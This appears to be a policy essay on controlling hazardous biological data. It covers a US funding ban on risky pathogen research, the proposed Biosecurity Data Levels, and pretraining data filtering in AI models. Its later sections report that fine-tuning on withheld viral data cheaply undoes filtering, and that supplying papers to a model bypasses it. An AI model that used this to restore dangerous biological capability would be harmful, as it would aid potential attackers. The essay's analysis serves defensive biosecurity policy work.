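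Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the ban as covering experiments like those in the H5N1 dispute. If so, the government would now refuse to fund such work, and there would be no paper for journals to consider publishing.

The policy asks much less of journals. It says they "should consider" procedures for reviewing borderline research, and that editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. A project's safety plan may include warning a journal before submission. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the policy as "not intended to impede" researchers' ability to conduct or publish basic or applied research.

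The ban also leaves out most work on AI. Scientists may build computational models and use them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. If they then propose to make the agent, the ordinary rules apply. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology but does not ban funding for it. So fine-tuning a model on published papers would normally be allowed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises an article in *Nature* by Norman and Bailey, who propose that dual-use policies take account of AI.

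Privately funded research is another gap. The policy only "strongly encourages" institutions that receive no federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

Scientists disagree about whether the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research goes too far. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks it could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, says it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The government had already paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and they are still on hold. Funding agencies have until mid-November to explain how they will apply the rules, so some of the uncertainty may be temporary.

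The policy has a slow and small effect on a training corpus. It may prevent a few future papers, but it removes none of the millions that people can already download.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Another approach controls the data behind papers without restricting the papers themselves. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed version with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

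| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users who have proved their identity |
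| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants worse than known natural ones, in families that could cause human pandemics | Users who have passed screening in advance |

Some biological models work much like language models but train on genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Bloomfield and colleagues base the levels on the assumption that such a model mainly gains abilities close to the content of its training data. They expect the greatest danger to come from data that links a virus's genes to what the virus does, because cells and bodies are too complicated for a model to work out those links from sequences alone.

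They acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong. Several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences, without such data. If models can generalise well enough from ordinary sequences, the scheme would protect the wrong material and need revision.

At the top two levels, scientists would use the data inside a trusted research environment, a type of secure computer system already used for health records in England and elsewhere. Researchers submit programs to run on the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Bloomfield and colleagues also want these systems to stop anyone from exporting the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, which would prevent its release as an open-weight model.

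Under one proposal, the US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules that would also bind privately funded scientists. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it. A committee would check each classification by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal to an independent body.

The proposal covers only newly created data. This avoids a hopeless attempt to withdraw data that is already public, but it also means the scheme would have little effect at first.

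### Would the levels cover written papers?

The rules proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues would mostly leave papers open. Each level is defined by what a model could learn, and the definitions don't exclude prose, but the examples are all research data, such as sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the rules to take account of how much data an experiment produces. A paper that discusses a dozen measurements would probably stay open, while a supplementary file with thousands might not.

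In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu, one of the scheme's designers, says she is concerned about specialised biological models that other people could fine-tune on data from the web. She says the scheme isn't aimed at off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

The proposal does cover text in results that leave a trusted research environment. Staff checking those results could block usable laboratory protocols, or release only summaries that nobody could follow as instructions. These checks would apply to work done with controlled data, but not to a methods section that a scientist wrote elsewhere.

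The scheme would therefore barely change an evaluator's corpus of papers. Reviews, protocols and patents would stay open. Everything about bacteria and chemical weapons would also stay open, because the restricted levels cover only viruses.

Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers it an open question whether controls need to cover only human pathogens or much more. She also notes that biological models and language models are converging. If one system could learn from both raw measurements and prose, it would make less sense to restrict only the measurements.

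### Slower science and slower outbreak response

The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) makes the most specific objection. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The post argues that much of this research would have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

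Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant and continuing outbreak. The post credits them for this but points out that in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be. A panel would have had to decide before the evidence was available, and it might not yet have met.

The scheme could automatically exempt any newly discovered human pathogen and let the panel impose restrictions later. Researchers could then share data without delay in the first few weeks of an outbreak, when speed matters most. But that data would stay public permanently, including data on a virus just found to be capable of spreading. The scheme therefore probably cannot be both fast in an outbreak and strict about new viruses.

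Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease specialists have similar worries about the funding ban. They think limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks.

Outside emergencies, the main drawbacks are delay and paperwork. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that earlier systems have worked badly. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The guaranteed deadlines and appeals in the BDL proposal are meant to address these problems, as is the suggestion that Congress pay for a secure system that small laboratories could use.

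Those remedies look sensible, but they depend on clear definitions, which the proposal doesn't yet have. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older dual-use policies for relying on scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They say the new board should turn the levels into objective rules that specify virus families and quantities of data. Until then, it is hard to know how many researchers the scheme would affect.

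The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes the main option as excluding "large swaths of data from training", but also notes that the most competitive AI systems start from models trained on enormous amounts of general data. Developers who excluded that much data might therefore end up with worse tools for medicine. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that they would restrict only a narrow part of the data, and Pannu says legitimate researchers should still have access, though not through anonymous downloads.

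### Data that is already public

Axios points out that nobody can recall data once it is on the open web. Whether this defeats the BDL scheme depends on how much future data will add to what people already have.

*Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the National Academies' chapter on data, gives some support for restricting data. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, so a single new collection in a data-poor area could make a large difference to what a model can do. Restricting new data would achieve much less where data is already plentiful, as with ordinary protein sequences.

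Such data is also much harder to produce than to copy, because producing it takes a laboratory, money and expertise. An attacker who can't download a dataset has to steal it or repeat the experiments, and both are much harder than fine-tuning a model. This is the best argument for acting before publication. It applies better to data than to prose, because a table with thousands of measurements is difficult to reconstruct from a summary, while a paper's main findings spread through abstracts, talks and reviews.

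Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that restricting a small amount of data could also allow more openness about models. If attackers can't get the data needed to make a model dangerous, developers have less reason to keep its weights private. This works only if attackers need the restricted data, and there is little reason to think they do for language models trained on public papers.

### Leaving public material out of training

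A developer can leave hazardous material out of a model's training without asking anyone to withdraw it, as OpenAI did when it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data. Developers of some open biological models have also left out sequences from certain viruses.

Pannu says these developers have had to guess which data is risky, because no expert body has told them. Each developer also decides only for its own models, so an attacker can choose a model whose developer filtered nothing, or train a filtered one on the missing data.

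Studies of biological sequence models suggest that withholding data sometimes works. Leaving viral data out of training makes these models worse at tasks involving viruses. But when researchers fine-tuned such models on public data of the kind the developers had excluded, the models gained some of the missing ability. In the earliest work, researchers couldn't tell how complete the recovery was because they had no unfiltered copy of the model for comparison.

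*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) trained filtered and unfiltered models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The study compared how well each predicted viral and non-viral proteins, then fine-tuned filtered models on the data that had been filtered out.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones improved quickly at viral tasks and the filtered ones fell further behind. On one test of predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models gained only about a third as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, both gained almost equally. This answers part of the National Academies' concern, at least for protein models, because removing viral data hardly reduced performance on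 other proteins.

Larger models also cost more to restore. They learned faster during fine-tuning, but they had so much more to recover that they needed more training overall. Fine-tuning still restored almost all the lost performance at every size, and for the largest model it cost less than $80 in computing. The researchers conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself. They think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but that is a projection well beyond the sizes they tested.

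The trend conflicts with Rathi and Radford's finding that larger language models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining. The two studies used different kinds of model and data, and the protein study trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. It is too early to say which pattern would hold for a large language model trained on papers.

The study also bears on Yassif's question about breadth. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but harmed viral prediction only about 1.6 times as much. Prediction worsened mostly for the virus families that the researchers had removed. Both results favour narrow controls, because restricting a few families would achieve much of the effect and leave other research alone. However, the tests measured skill at predicting proteins, and no benchmark yet converts that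 skill into a level of danger.

### Is delay worth having?

None of these measures can stop a skilled and patient attacker for good. They can still be worth having if they delay misuse or put off less capable people. A rough estimate of the benefit of delay is:

risk avoided ≈ (yearly risk with access − yearly risk without access) × years of delay

Restricting a dataset can reduce risk even if it eventually leaks. Nobody has reliable numbers, but suppose a new dataset would raise the chance of a serious attack from 0.5% to 0.6% a year. Keeping it controlled for five years would avoid about half a percentage point of risk in total. If vaccines and detection improve during those years, a later leak will also do less harm.

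The same calculation can weigh against restriction. Controls could cause deaths by slowing the response to a natural outbreak, and natural outbreaks are far more common than biological attacks. A restriction is easier to justify when few scientists need the data, an attacker would gain a lot from it, and there is no other source.

Detailed measurements on the most dangerous viruses could meet all three conditions. Pannu argues for restricting them before anyone is sure of the danger, because experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI could do. That is a reasonable argument for a narrow rule but a poor one for a broad rule, since the same uncertainty could justify restricting almost anything.

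Papers that are already open meet none of the conditions, because many people use them, each paper adds little, and they have been widely copied. Removing them from public archives would hurt legitimate readers and barely hinder an attacker.

Filtering papers out of a model's training data is easier to defend than restricting publication, because everyone can still read them. But it may add little to an attacker's costs. The protein study estimates that fine-tuning could undo the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' language models for less than $100, though O'Brien and colleagues interpret their experiments less pessimistically. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model, which may not be true of every attacker. Filtering also doesn't stop someone from giving the model the missing papers to read. It therefore seems worth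 doing where it leaves the model's other abilities intact, as long as the developer doesn't rely on it.
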